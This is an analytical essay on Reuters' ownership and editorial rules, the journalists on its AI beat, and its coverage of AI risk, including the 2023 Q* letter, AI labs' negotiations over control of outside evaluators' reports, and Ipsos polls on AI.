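# Reuters' technology desk: its rules, its AI reporters and how it covers AI risk

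## Reuters' ownership, Trust Principles and house style

Reuters is an international news agency, or wire service, which reports news and sells it to other newsrooms, firms and governments. Paul Julius Reuter founded it in London in 1851, and since 2008 it has belonged to Thomson Reuters, a Canadian company that sells information and software to lawyers, accountants and large corporations. Reuters had about 2,500 journalists in late 2025. Some of them cover the companies that build artificial intelligence, the chips it runs on, the governments that try to regulate it and the people who warn that it could end in catastrophe.

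Reuters takes no editorial position on those warnings. Readers can only infer a stance from the stories it chooses, the people it quotes and the words it uses. Most of the rules behind those choices predate coverage of AI risk.

### What Reuters sells, and to whom

A newspaper that subscribes to Reuters can print a story from Beijing without sending a reporter there. Thomson Reuters' *First Quarter Report* (2026) lists the agency's other customers as broadcasters and other media organisations, professionals, and the public, through Reuters.com. Financial firms can buy Reuters news only through London Stock Exchange Group products.

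Reuters is a small part of its parent, Thomson Reuters. The parent took in $2.09 billion in the first three months of 2026, and 85% of that came from the three divisions that serve legal, corporate and tax customers. Printed books and printing services brought in another 5%, leaving about a tenth for Reuters. Adjusted earnings at Reuters fell 13% from a year earlier, while those of the three big divisions rose 9%. Thomson Reuters makes most of its money from professional software, which now runs on AI.

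### The Trust Principles and the company that guards them

According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, the agency's commitments to independence date from 1941, when two British press bodies, the Newspaper Proprietors Association and the Press Association, owned Reuters and agreed on them in the middle of the war. There are five:

- Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group, or faction".
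- Thomson Reuters must preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias in full.
- Reuters must supply unbiased and reliable news to its media subscribers and to the businesses, governments, institutions and individuals with whom it has contracts.
- Thomson Reuters must pay due regard to the many interests it serves besides the media.
- The company must spare no effort to develop its news and other products, so that it keeps its leading position.

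The last two are commercial. An executive who wanted to justify heavy spending on AI could cite the fifth.

A separate body, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, exists to see that Thomson Reuters keeps these promises. It has 14 to 18 directors, known as trustees. Reuters set up the body in 1984, when Reuters first sold shares to the public and any rich buyer could in theory have taken over the news agency.

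The trustees monitor the company by meeting at least twice a year, receiving reports on the business, including the news operation, and talking to the board and senior managers. If someone tries to buy a large stake in Thomson Reuters or take control of it, the Founders Share gives the trustees extra votes to resist the attempt. Thomson Reuters must also get the trustees' consent before selling the news business or making another major deal involving it. The company's charter obliges its directors to have due regard to the principles, although they must reconcile this with their other duties.

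These powers cover ownership, and none of the rights that Thomson Reuters describes lets a trustee order or stop a story. The fairness of any particular article on AI therefore depends on editors.

The company has a limited say in who becomes a trustee. Two representatives of its board sit on the committee that nominates trustees, along with the trustees' chairman, the deputy chairman and three other trustees the chairman chooses. The committee also has outside members, and the chairman consults the European Court of Human Rights about appointments to the committee. Stephen Toope, a former head of the University of Cambridge, was to succeed Kim Williams as chairman when Thomson Reuters (2026) announced Williams's retirement in January.

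The Thomson family's stake in Thomson Reuters is in tension with the first principle, because on a plain reading a family that owns most of the shares is "one interest". The family holds most of its stake through a private company, Woodbridge, which held 67.91% of the common shares on 31 March 2026, according to Thomson Investments Limited's *Schedule 13D* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Other family holdings brought the total to 70.56%.

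When the Thomson family's company agreed to buy Reuters in 2007, Pehr Gyllenhammar, then chair of the trustees, said they had waived the first principle for the family because Reuters was financially weak and its principles would mean nothing if it could not survive. In return, the family agreed to vote as the trustees directed on any matter the trustees judged a threat to the principles.

This answer frankly admits an exception to the principle, but the exception limits what the safeguard can do. The trustees' extra votes are a defence against a newcomer, and the family already has control. Against the family, the trustees can rely on its promise and on their veto over a sale of the news business. Only an open dispute between the family and the trustees would show how strong that promise is.

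### How a Reuters story is built

Reuters sets out its everyday rules for reporters in *Standards & Values*, part of the agency's handbook. The May 2024 version opens with ten "hallmarks", including accuracy, fair comment and the open correction of errors. A story about AI chips shows how reporters apply most of the rules, and where one or two are hard to apply.

Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (12 November 2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent computers with Nvidia chips at data centres outside China because they feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would lead Washington to restrict such rentals. US export controls did not yet cover them. KSEV, a talk-radio station in Houston, carried the text on its website. The dateline and the closing credit, to "Reuters Staff" and two named editors, identify it as a Reuters story.

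Reuters uses the dateline "BEIJING, Nov 12 (Reuters)" to claim that the reporting happened in Beijing. It allows a dateline only where staff or freelancers on the spot are giving it information, and any writer named on the story must have been there. This story names no reporter, so readers cannot judge it by its author's record.

The most important fact comes right after the dateline. News agencies have long written this way, which lets a client short of space cut a story from the bottom and still have the news. The opening sentence here covers who was doing what, why, and how Reuters knew. The explanation of the chips' purpose comes several paragraphs later.

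Reuters then gives a source for almost every claim. It attributes the rentals to "three people familiar with the matter" and the plans of smaller laboratories to "two of the people". The difference is deliberate, because Reuters forbids its staff to write "sources" when they have only one and asks them to be exact about what they do not know. It credits The New York Times for an allegation of spying at the centre of the scandal, says it "could not independently verify" the claim and notes China's denial.

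**Anonymous sources.** An anonymous source is someone the reporter knows but does not name. Reuters prefers named sources and tells reporters to press people to go on the record. It accepts unnamed sources when they offer information of market or public interest that is not otherwise available. The reporter should weigh the source's track record, position and motive. The reporter must also reveal the source's identity to a supervisor who has a legitimate editorial reason to ask.

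Reuters prefers two sources to one. It will run a story based on a single unnamed source only in exceptional cases, when the source is trusted and has direct knowledge, and only after special authorisation.

Readers can't see these checks. Under the handbook, reporters should also give as much detail about a source as they can, and "familiar with the matter" gives very little. The three people in the Nvidia story might work for Chinese AI companies, or for data-centre operators who would gain from talk of a rush. Their reason for anonymity, "because of the sensitivity of the matter", doesn't show which. Readers have to place the same trust in much of Reuters' AI reporting, including its 2023 story on Q*, an OpenAI research project.

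**Comment and fairness.** Reporters must give the people and companies in a story a chance to reply. In the story, Reuters wrote that Nvidia, Tencent, Alibaba and the US Commerce Department "did not immediately respond", which leaves room for a later answer. Under the handbook, reporters should avoid writing that someone "failed" to comment, because the verb implies a judgement, and must never present charges as a sign of guilt. The story's passage on an alleged smuggling scheme ends with "The defendants have not been convicted."

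The same page of the handbook lists "fears" among the words that may suggest a reporter is taking sides. Yet the Nvidia story describes companies that "fear" the controversy and has a headline about "fear of US curbs", so the rule seems to be more a caution than a ban. It matters for AI coverage because much of the news is about what people fear.

**Corrections.** Reuters promises to correct errors promptly, clearly and comprehensively. An older-style list in its *Handbook of Journalism* includes "Always correct an error openly" as an "absolute". This is particularly important for a news agency because its clients may already have published a mistake by the time the agency finds it.

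**News and opinion.** Reuters reporters may not put their own opinions into news stories. They may include other people's opinions if these are authoritative and come from a named source. Columnists may argue a case under their own names, in labelled pieces with a disclaimer that the views are not those of Reuters. The same applies to Breakingviews, the agency's commentary service, so a Breakingviews column that calls fears of AI overblown or justified shows what its author thinks and doesn't indicate the newsroom's position.

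The rule has a large effect on coverage of existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Reporters cannot call the danger convincing or absurd themselves, so a named source with some standing has to say it. Reuters also doesn't promise every side equal space, and the leader of a fringe group may deserve less than a mainstream party. Editors therefore have to decide who counts as an authority on AI and which views are fringe, without a rule written for the purpose.

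### The owner's interests in AI

Thomson Reuters has a lot of money at stake in the AI industry, which its reporters cover. It spends about $200 million a year building AI tools, which it markets to professionals as "fiduciary-grade AI", meaning AI fit for people with legal duties of care. It also spent $212 million on acquisitions in the first quarter of 2026, and reported that nearly all of this went on Noetica, a New York start-up that uses AI to analyse the terms of business deals.

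Reuters also licenses its news to AI companies so that their products can draw on it. Meta signed such an agreement in 2024 for its chatbot.

The third interest is a lawsuit. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose "headnotes" summarise the points of law in court opinions. In 2020 it sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up, for copying thousands of headnotes to train a competing search engine. Ross closed its platform the next year, blaming the cost of the case, but kept arguing that the copying was fair use, the American rule that allows some uses of protected work without permission. A federal judge in Delaware rejected this defence in 2025, ruling that Ross had used the headnotes to build a rival product.

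On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, agreed with him. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, which produces new text or images. But copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

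Ross asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the three judges had repeatedly "asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*, reported that the court refused on 2 December and that Ross would petition the Supreme Court, which hears only a small share of the cases brought to it.

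Thomson Reuters would benefit from a strict rule on training data. Its own AI products draw on material it owns, and companies would have more reason to pay for news if they needed permission to use it.

Reuters has specific rules for stories about its parent, because markets may read them as the official line. A senior regional editor and the global editor for ethics and standards must see the story before publication. The story must include comment from a company spokesman and state the connection. The agency's report on the appeal, republished by the insurance trade site Claims Journal as *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), meets the last two requirements. It quotes the company and discloses in its sixth paragraph that Thomson Reuters is the parent of Reuters News. It also notes that Ross did not immediately respond and sets out the technology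 companies' side of the wider argument. It does not mention that Reuters licenses news to AI companies, though that is the interest most relevant to the "dozens of lawsuits" it describes.

The safeguards for AI companies in general are less specific. Reuters bars its journalists from shaping coverage to suit the commercial interests of the agency or its parent, and from negotiating sales contracts with customers. They may not report on a company in which they or their immediate family have a financial interest, so a journalist who owns Nvidia shares may not write about Nvidia. A reporter who follows a company may not take part in its events. Stories must disclose a connection to Thomson Reuters or its affiliates, but this duty does not extend to customers, so a story about an AI company that pays for Reuters news need not mention the payment.

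Critics of the Ross case have mostly focused on the law. Authors Alliance, a group that favours wide access to written work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misread the doctrine of merger, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That argument has no bearing on how Reuters reported the case. The gap over licensing is still a fair criticism of the disclosure rules, and one extra sentence in the relevant stories would close it.

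## Who covers AI at Reuters

Several teams at Reuters cover AI. The technology desk follows the companies and shares stories with investigative reporters and colleagues who cover deals and government policy. Reporters change jobs often, so any account of who covers what can soon be out of date.

### The technology desk and its neighbours

Ken Li oversees technology coverage from New York. He left Reuters in 2014 to help found Recode, a technology news site, and returned in 2018. Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, published the staff memo announcing his appointment as global industry editor for technology, a job he held by August 2022. *Reuters hires Lee as media editor* (Roush, 2026) quotes a report still describing him as global tech editor on 30 April 2026.

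Reuters appointed Li before ChatGPT was released. The memo described his subject as some of the world's most powerful companies at a time of "unprecedented scrutiny from governments and regulators". That description still fits much of Reuters' AI coverage.

The desk has reporters in San Francisco, New York, Washington, Brussels and Asia, and not all of them answer to Li. The same memo announced a new post of China technology correspondent, to cover industry policy, regulation and society. Eduardo Baptista took the job and reported to another editor, Brenda Goh. It is unconfirmed whether either still holds the same role.

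Two other teams have their own editors. Dawn Kopecki, corporate finance editor for the Americas in February 2026, announces appointments to the deals team, which covers mergers and share sales. Mike Williams, the global enterprise editor, oversees longer projects. According to *Reuters hires Schoofs as international investigations editor* (Roush, 2026), Williams hired Mark Schoofs, who had launched the investigative team at BuzzFeed News, for that job in January 2026. Schoofs was to start in Mexico City that spring. Reuters' longer work on AI includes Jeff Horwitz's 2025 investigation of Meta's chatbots.

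Breakingviews has its own writers who cover AI, including Karen Kwok. Roush (2026) reported Kwok's move to New York in *Reuters Breakingviews columnist Kwok moves to US to write about tech*.

### How the teams combined on one story

Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), published on 11 June, shows how these teams work together. It describes the rivalry between OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes the chatbot Claude. Deepa Seetharaman, a technology correspondent in San Francisco, wrote it with Echo Wang, a deals editor in New York. The copy on Inside Retail, a trade site, also credits reporting by Milana Vinn, Kenrick Cai and Jeffrey Dastin, and lists Li as one of three editors.

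Part of the story explains why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did. OpenAI officials had considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside the GPT-4 model. In mid-November 2022 they heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Reuters' sources for this account were four people familiar with the matter.

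According to the opening sentence, the AI boom "might not have arrived so quickly" without the rivalry. The evidence supports a fairly modest version of that claim. OpenAI released its chatbot about four months before a date it had considered. Without the rivalry, it might have missed that date or moved the release forward for some other reason.

Wang's specialism is more visible in the passages on the companies' plans to go public. In May many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing with US regulators on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Executives at both companies had pressed their advisers for news of the other company's plans. Some banks that worked for both put up barriers between their teams to stop leaks.

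The two companies also disagree about how to count revenue. Anthropic counts everything its customers pay, including the share that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google. OpenAI counts only what is left after paying its partner Microsoft. In an April memo that Reuters saw, OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic replied that it follows established practice, because it is the main seller and its cloud partners are distribution channels.

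An investor comparing the two companies would need to know this, while a reader interested in how competition affects AI releases would care more about the events of 2022. One reporter would struggle to get both, since that would take contacts among bankers and investors for the first and people who were inside OpenAI for the second.

Much of the private detail comes from unnamed people, who could be on either side of the rivalry between the two companies' chief executives. The memo is stronger evidence, but only of what OpenAI told its employees. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry.

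### AI companies and their financing

Seetharaman has the most explicit AI beat in the group. The National Press Foundation, which trains journalists, says she focuses on "AI and OpenAI", including research, company strategy and the global implications of AI. She began her career at Reuters, then spent a decade at The Wall Street Journal, where she was the lead reporter on Facebook before turning to AI. Her latest confirmed Reuters byline on AI is from June 2026.

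Wang took charge of mergers and acquisitions coverage in early 2026, after leading coverage of companies' first share sales. In her first week she broke the news that Elon Musk's SpaceX was buying xAI, another of his companies. In a memo included in Roush (2026), *Wang named M&A deals editor at Reuters*, Kopecki also credits her with revealing OpenAI's plans to go public.

Krystal Hu moved from covering deals to covering technology. Roush (2022) reported in *Reuters names Hu to cover tech financing and VC* that she would join Li's team that September to cover venture capital, the money investors put into young companies. In 2025, the conference organiser HumanX still listed her on its *Krystal Hu* page as Reuters' venture capital and start-ups reporter, with AI among her subjects. Her role in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

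Jeffrey Dastin has written about AI since before the current boom. In October 2018 he was the first to report that Amazon had built and abandoned a program for choosing job applicants. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five people familiar with the project.

Amazon began the work in 2014 with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The goal was software that could score applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and places, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. Those CVs covered ten years, and most came from men.

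The models learned to give little weight to skills many applicants shared, such as writing computer code. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, among them "executed" and "captured". They also marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

Amazon changed the programs so that these terms no longer counted against anyone, but the models could still have discriminated in other ways. The software also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

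The story is good evidence that past hiring data can teach a program to prefer men, but weaker evidence that Amazon turned women away because of the software. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its output. Dastin did not say how many women, if any, lost a job or an interview as a result.

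Seven years later Dastin profiled Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"* (Dastin, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, and dozens of other people. Dastin described Hassabis as a scientist whose pursuit of advanced AI, and wish to control it, had sometimes worked against Google's profits.

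Dastin was the first to report that DeepMind had held talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, about using AI to trade in financial markets. DeepMind later continued the project alone, and it faded away. He also used public British company filings, which show that DeepMind took in more than $7.8 billion over the five years to 2024, all of it from other parts of Google's parent company.

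The profile is out of date on Hassabis's role. He stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, which gives him more room for the scientific side of AI, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

Dastin's latest confirmed story on AI, from 26 August 2026, is an interview with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. A directory entry, *Jeffrey Dastin*, credits him with the version in The Independent. AsiaOne's *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026) shows that Gates wanted to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, to discuss the dangers of AI. Gates thought China might agree to restrict the release of dangerous models if the United States acted first. He favoured rules modelled partly on nuclear inspections and aviation standards.

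Anna Tong, who shared the byline on the 2023 Q* story with Dastin and Hu, no longer works for Reuters. She moved to Forbes in October 2025 to cover AI, according to Roush (2025) in *Forbes hires Tong to cover artificial intelligence*. Old profiles still call her a Reuters correspondent, including those titled *Anna Tong* from the business school INSEAD and the life-sciences trade group Biocom.

### Chips and export controls

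Stephen Nellis and Max Cherney have covered the chip industry from California. In October 2023, they and their colleagues Tong and Christopher Bing reported that OpenAI was considering making its own AI chips and had looked at a company it might buy. OpenAI had not yet decided to go ahead.

A year later Nellis returned to the subject with Hu and Fanny Potkin, a reporter in Asia. They found that OpenAI was designing a chip with Broadcom, an American chip company, and had arranged for TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make it. OpenAI had shelved a much more expensive idea, which was to build a network of chip factories. Together the two stories showed investors in these companies that a large Nvidia customer was trying to depend on it less.

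Karen Freifeld has covered export controls, a subject that involves both the chip business and national security. In November 2024 she and Potkin reported that the US government had ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department gave the order by letter, which lets it restrict a particular company's exports without first writing a general rule. Such an order can take effect before the public hears of it, so investors can learn of it from a reporter with good sources when no published regulation would tell them.

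The current roles of Nellis, Cherney and Freifeld are unconfirmed. The November 2026 story about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips abroad shows that Reuters still covers their subjects closely, but it has no named author.

### Regulation in Brussels and Washington

Foo Yun Chee has long covered competition policy in Brussels, where the European Commission investigates large technology companies and can fine them. She has also covered the EU's AI Act, and in December 2023 she reported on the political deal on the act with Martin Coulter and Supantha Mukherjee. The deal set rules for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and for governments' use of AI in biometric surveillance. Her role in late 2026 is also unconfirmed.

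Having one reporter cover both subjects makes sense because the same few companies are often involved in each. It may also encourage stories about which companies a rule will help or hurt. Business readers reasonably want to know that, but AI laws also affect people who don't invest.

Courtney Rozen began covering US technology policy in February 2026, after covering federal workers and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. *Reuters taps Rozen to cover tech policy* (Roush, 2026) listed social media regulation, AI policy and children's online safety as her first subjects. Rozen was especially interested in the industry's relations with the Trump administration and state governments, which have passed AI laws of their own.

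### Whether anyone covers AI safety

None of these reporters' published job descriptions lists AI safety as a beat. Rozen's comes closest, since AI policy includes safety laws, and Seetharaman's is broad enough to include safety research. Reuters could have a lesser-known safety specialist elsewhere in its newsroom.

These assignments make some stories much more likely than others. A reporter who covers share sales will hear about a filing, and one who covers export controls will hear about a new restriction. No reporter is assigned to cover research on whether people can keep control of advanced AI. That research is more likely to reach Reuters' readers when it affects a company, a law or a well-known person, as it did in the Gates interview.

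In his profile of Hassabis, Dastin cited four people who said OpenAI's leaders had made Hassabis an offer around 2019. Two of them said an OpenAI executive had proposed that whichever laboratory came close to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person) should tell the other, and that the two should then work together. Hassabis declined the offer, which was meant to make sure neither laboratory cut corners on safety.

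A safety reporter might have led with that, presenting it as an early attempt by two rivals to avoid a race. Dastin first mentions it as one of the times Hassabis passed up something that might have helped Google's business, and explains the safety motive much later. Both readings fit the facts, and the business one naturally comes first in a profile about profits.

There is a good case for leaving safety to reporters who cover companies, because they know people inside the laboratories. A specialist who mostly spoke to academics and campaigners might never have heard about the 2019 offer. Reuters also sometimes covers safety directly, as in its October 2026 story on outside evaluators of AI models. But company reporters also have to cover earnings, product launches and share sales, and they can easily put off a slow-moving safety story that affects none of these.

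## How Reuters presents existential and near-term AI risk

When Reuters mentions human extinction or a loss of control over AI in a news story, it normally attributes the claim to a named scientist or an anonymous source. The story usually also covers a commercial or political event, such as a share sale or an election.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a September story about an opinion poll, is typical. It mentioned a researcher who had left Anthropic over concerns that AI could eventually pose an existential threat. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, puts the chance of such an event in the next decade above 10%. Reuters did not say whether that figure was reasonable. The surrounding paragraphs covered jobs, cybersecurity, data centres and the coming midterm elections.

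Reuters describes harm more plainly when it has already happened. In August 2025 its Washington reporters Lange and Alper wrote, without naming a source, that some applications had let bots "hold romantic conversations with children", a subject of the agency's investigation of Meta's chatbots. This is partly because nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way a reporter can check what a chatbot did last year.

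### The letter about Q*

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and gave little explanation. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within days. Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) then offered a partial explanation in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*. They reported that several researchers had sent the board a letter before the firing about a discovery "that they said could threaten humanity".

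The discovery was Q* (pronounced Q-Star), a model that could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. It did math only at a grade-school level, but its results made researchers very optimistic about its future.

The claim of danger in that opening sentence came from two people who told Reuters what the researchers had told the board. Reuters itself never called Q* a threat. Only one person described what the model could do. Reuters said it had not seen the letter, had received no response from the people who wrote it and could not verify the model's abilities.

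The sources also did not specify which safety concerns the letter raised. Reuters instead added background, writing that computer scientists had long discussed the dangers of very capable AI, such as the chance that it would see an advantage in wiping people out. That example did not come from the letter, though a hurried reader could easily think it did.

Reuters covers the commercial side near the end of the article, describing ChatGPT's growth and Microsoft's investment. It then quotes Altman telling a summit that he had recently been in the room for a major advance, and closes with "A day later, the board fired Altman." All of this is accurate, but the order encourages readers to connect the advance with the firing.

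Reuters was more direct about that connection at first. In its earliest version, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV still carries, it described the letter and the algorithm as "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman". One source said Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, had told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". The original headline used the same verb and survives in the web address of the copy Reuters supplied to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. In the headline now shown on that page, researchers only "warned" the board.

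In the next version, Reuters called the letter "a key development ahead of" the firing and reported that Murati had said only that someone sent it. In the final version, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), Reuters changed the phrase to "key developments before" and said the researchers "wrote" the letter, where earlier versions had said "sent". Reuters also replaced a loose definition of artificial general intelligence, "AI systems that are smarter than humans", with OpenAI's narrower one about economically valuable tasks.

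These edits turned a claim about cause into a claim about timing. All three versions described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances, so the first headline was stronger than the article.

The softer verb changed the story's main claim, and the final version on the site of Pakistan's Express Tribune has no note about the change. News agencies constantly update developing stories, and a softer verb isn't always a correction, but a note here would have been in keeping with Reuters' promise to correct errors openly.

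The story combined three matters that readers still have to separate. One is whether Q* existed, and the evidence that it did is good. The Information, a technology news site, reported on Q* the same evening but, as The Decoder pointed out, did not report the letter. In July 2024 Reuters described an OpenAI project called Strawberry, which aimed at human-level reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) identifies Strawberry as the then-current version of Q*.

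OpenAI later released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Goldman (2024) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* that by December 2024 Altman was presenting one of them, o3, as the start of the "next phase" of AI. The researchers' optimism about mathematics therefore looks well founded. The later models' success doesn't show whether the 2023 model was itself dangerous.

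The letter is in more doubt. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) quotes a person familiar with the matter who said the board never received such a letter. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) reports that two people familiar with the board's thinking told another news site, The Messenger, the same thing and said it was unclear whether anyone had written a letter at all.

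The Verge also presented a statement from OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, as a refutation. Bolton said that Murati had told employees what the media reports were about but "did not comment on the accuracy of the information". This undercuts the claim that Murati had confirmed the letter's role, but it is not a denial that the letter existed.

Nick Heer, a technology blogger, noted in *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* that The Verge had one source against Reuters' two. Counting sources doesn't help much, because each may have known different things. Researchers could have written a letter that never reached the directors, which would fit most of what both outlets reported.

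The claim that the letter caused the firing is the weakest. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a case against Altman based on his conduct. Murati told board members she had doubts about his leadership. She, the director Helen Toner and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever then began to document what he did.

Later testimony supports this. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described a long memo he had written for directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Toner said when she resigned that the board had not acted out of a desire to slow OpenAI's work. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the affair, also blamed a loss of trust and ruled out product safety concerns as a cause. The letter might still have added to the directors' worries, but the original headline made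 a much stronger claim.

### The fight over outside evaluators

In October 2026, AI companies were promising to let outsiders examine their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI sought "significant control" over what these evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

In the second paragraph, Reuters reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly said he wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI had publicly endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters put these statements next to its account of the private negotiation without accusing either company of hypocrisy.

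Two people familiar with the discussions supplied the main claim. One of them also said that, to prevent leaks, laboratory employees might watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator based inside one laboratory might have to stay away from other laboratories. A third person, who knew about past dealings with the laboratories, said that valuable trade secrets can also be the information an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

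The first two people would not be named "as the matter was private". Readers learn less from that reason than from the one in the Q* story, where a source lacked authority to speak for the company and so probably worked there. The people in the October story could have been evaluators who stood to gain from publicity about the terms.

Reuters weighed danger against money most openly in one sentence about the "tension" in the talks. On one side Reuters put "a need" to tell the world about "powerful and potentially dangerous AI", and on the other the "demands" for secrecy made by companies "seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major IPOs" (first sales of shares to the public).

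Reuters attributed none of that sentence to a source. The wording leans towards disclosure, because it gives the public a "need" and the companies "demands" and a financial motive. Reuters called AI potentially dangerous in its own words, but gave the more extreme claim in the next paragraph the usual attribution, writing that "some of its creators warn" that the technology may be advancing beyond humanity's ability to manage it.

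AI companies can also keep information secret for safety reasons. Two days after the story, Anthropic argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information about its safety work was commercially sensitive and could also help malicious actors.

The companies' replies narrow the accusation. Stan (2026) recounts in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the sources said both laboratories wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential details without seeking approval of whole reports, and let evaluators say when the cuts were large.

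Other outlets that retold the story contradicted each other on an important detail of the contract terms Reuters had seen. Stan wrote that the terms let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) says that contracts prevent such disclosure without authorisation. Radar Digital's account is more plausible, since evaluators who could already publish trade secrets would have had little to negotiate about.

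Events over the next few weeks supported the third source. Anthropic gave a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, employee-like access to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to tell readers about the redactions.

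A British parliamentary committee then asked about the missing material. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused to hand it over because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Reuters had identified a real conflict, but "control" is too strong a word when the evaluator can publish its conclusions and say what is missing.

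### What the polls ask

Reuters also commissions polls on AI from Ipsos, a market research company. Reuters helps create this news, because there are no results to report until someone chooses the questions.

Reuters' May 2023 story *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* led with danger to civilisation. Later stories led with jobs, including *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* in June 2026. By September the lead was how AI companies behave.

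| Interviews | US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 May 2023 | 4,415 | Could AI threaten civilisation? | 61% believed it could |
| 13–18 August 2025 | 4,446 | Are you concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently? | 71% were concerned |
| 3–8 June 2026 | 4,531 | Do you worry that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work? | 53% were worried |
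| 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% said they had not |

The table paraphrases the questions, and because they differ, the four results do not form a trend. A person can expect AI to cause mass unemployment and still feel safe at home, so the fall from 71% to 53% doesn't mean that anyone became less worried. The September question is about companies' conduct, and someone who thinks extinction is absurd could still answer that the companies have done too little about fraud.

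Reuters compared results over time only where it had a similar earlier question. In June 2026, 73% of Americans were worried about increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023. The "new high" in the September story was the 39% who thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. That rise is within the poll's 3-point margin of error, so it may be due to chance.

The 2023 headline was also a little stronger than the finding. Respondents believed that AI "could" threaten civilisation, but the headline left out "could".

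The results Reuters leaves out of a poll story can reveal as much about its coverage as the headline. In August 2025 Ipsos also asked whether AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, and 67% said it would. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) puts this result beside the one on jobs. Lange and Alper left it out of their story but included worries about political chaos (77%), electricity use (61%) and people preferring AI companions to human ones (about two-thirds).

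Here a near-term angle clearly displaced a question about loss of control, but this is only one story, and unemployment is a natural lead for reporters in Washington. Lange also wrote the June 2026 story, with technology policy reporter Courtney Rozen. The poll stories may therefore reflect the priorities of political reporters and their editors more than the technology desk's judgement.

### Hype or understatement

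A content analysis can test such impressions by counting features across many articles. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute, an Oxford research centre separate from the newsroom, did this in 2018 with 760 articles from six British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were mainly about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry. The study predates ChatGPT and did not include Reuters, so its findings are a reason to check Reuters' own stories but cannot replace a count of them.

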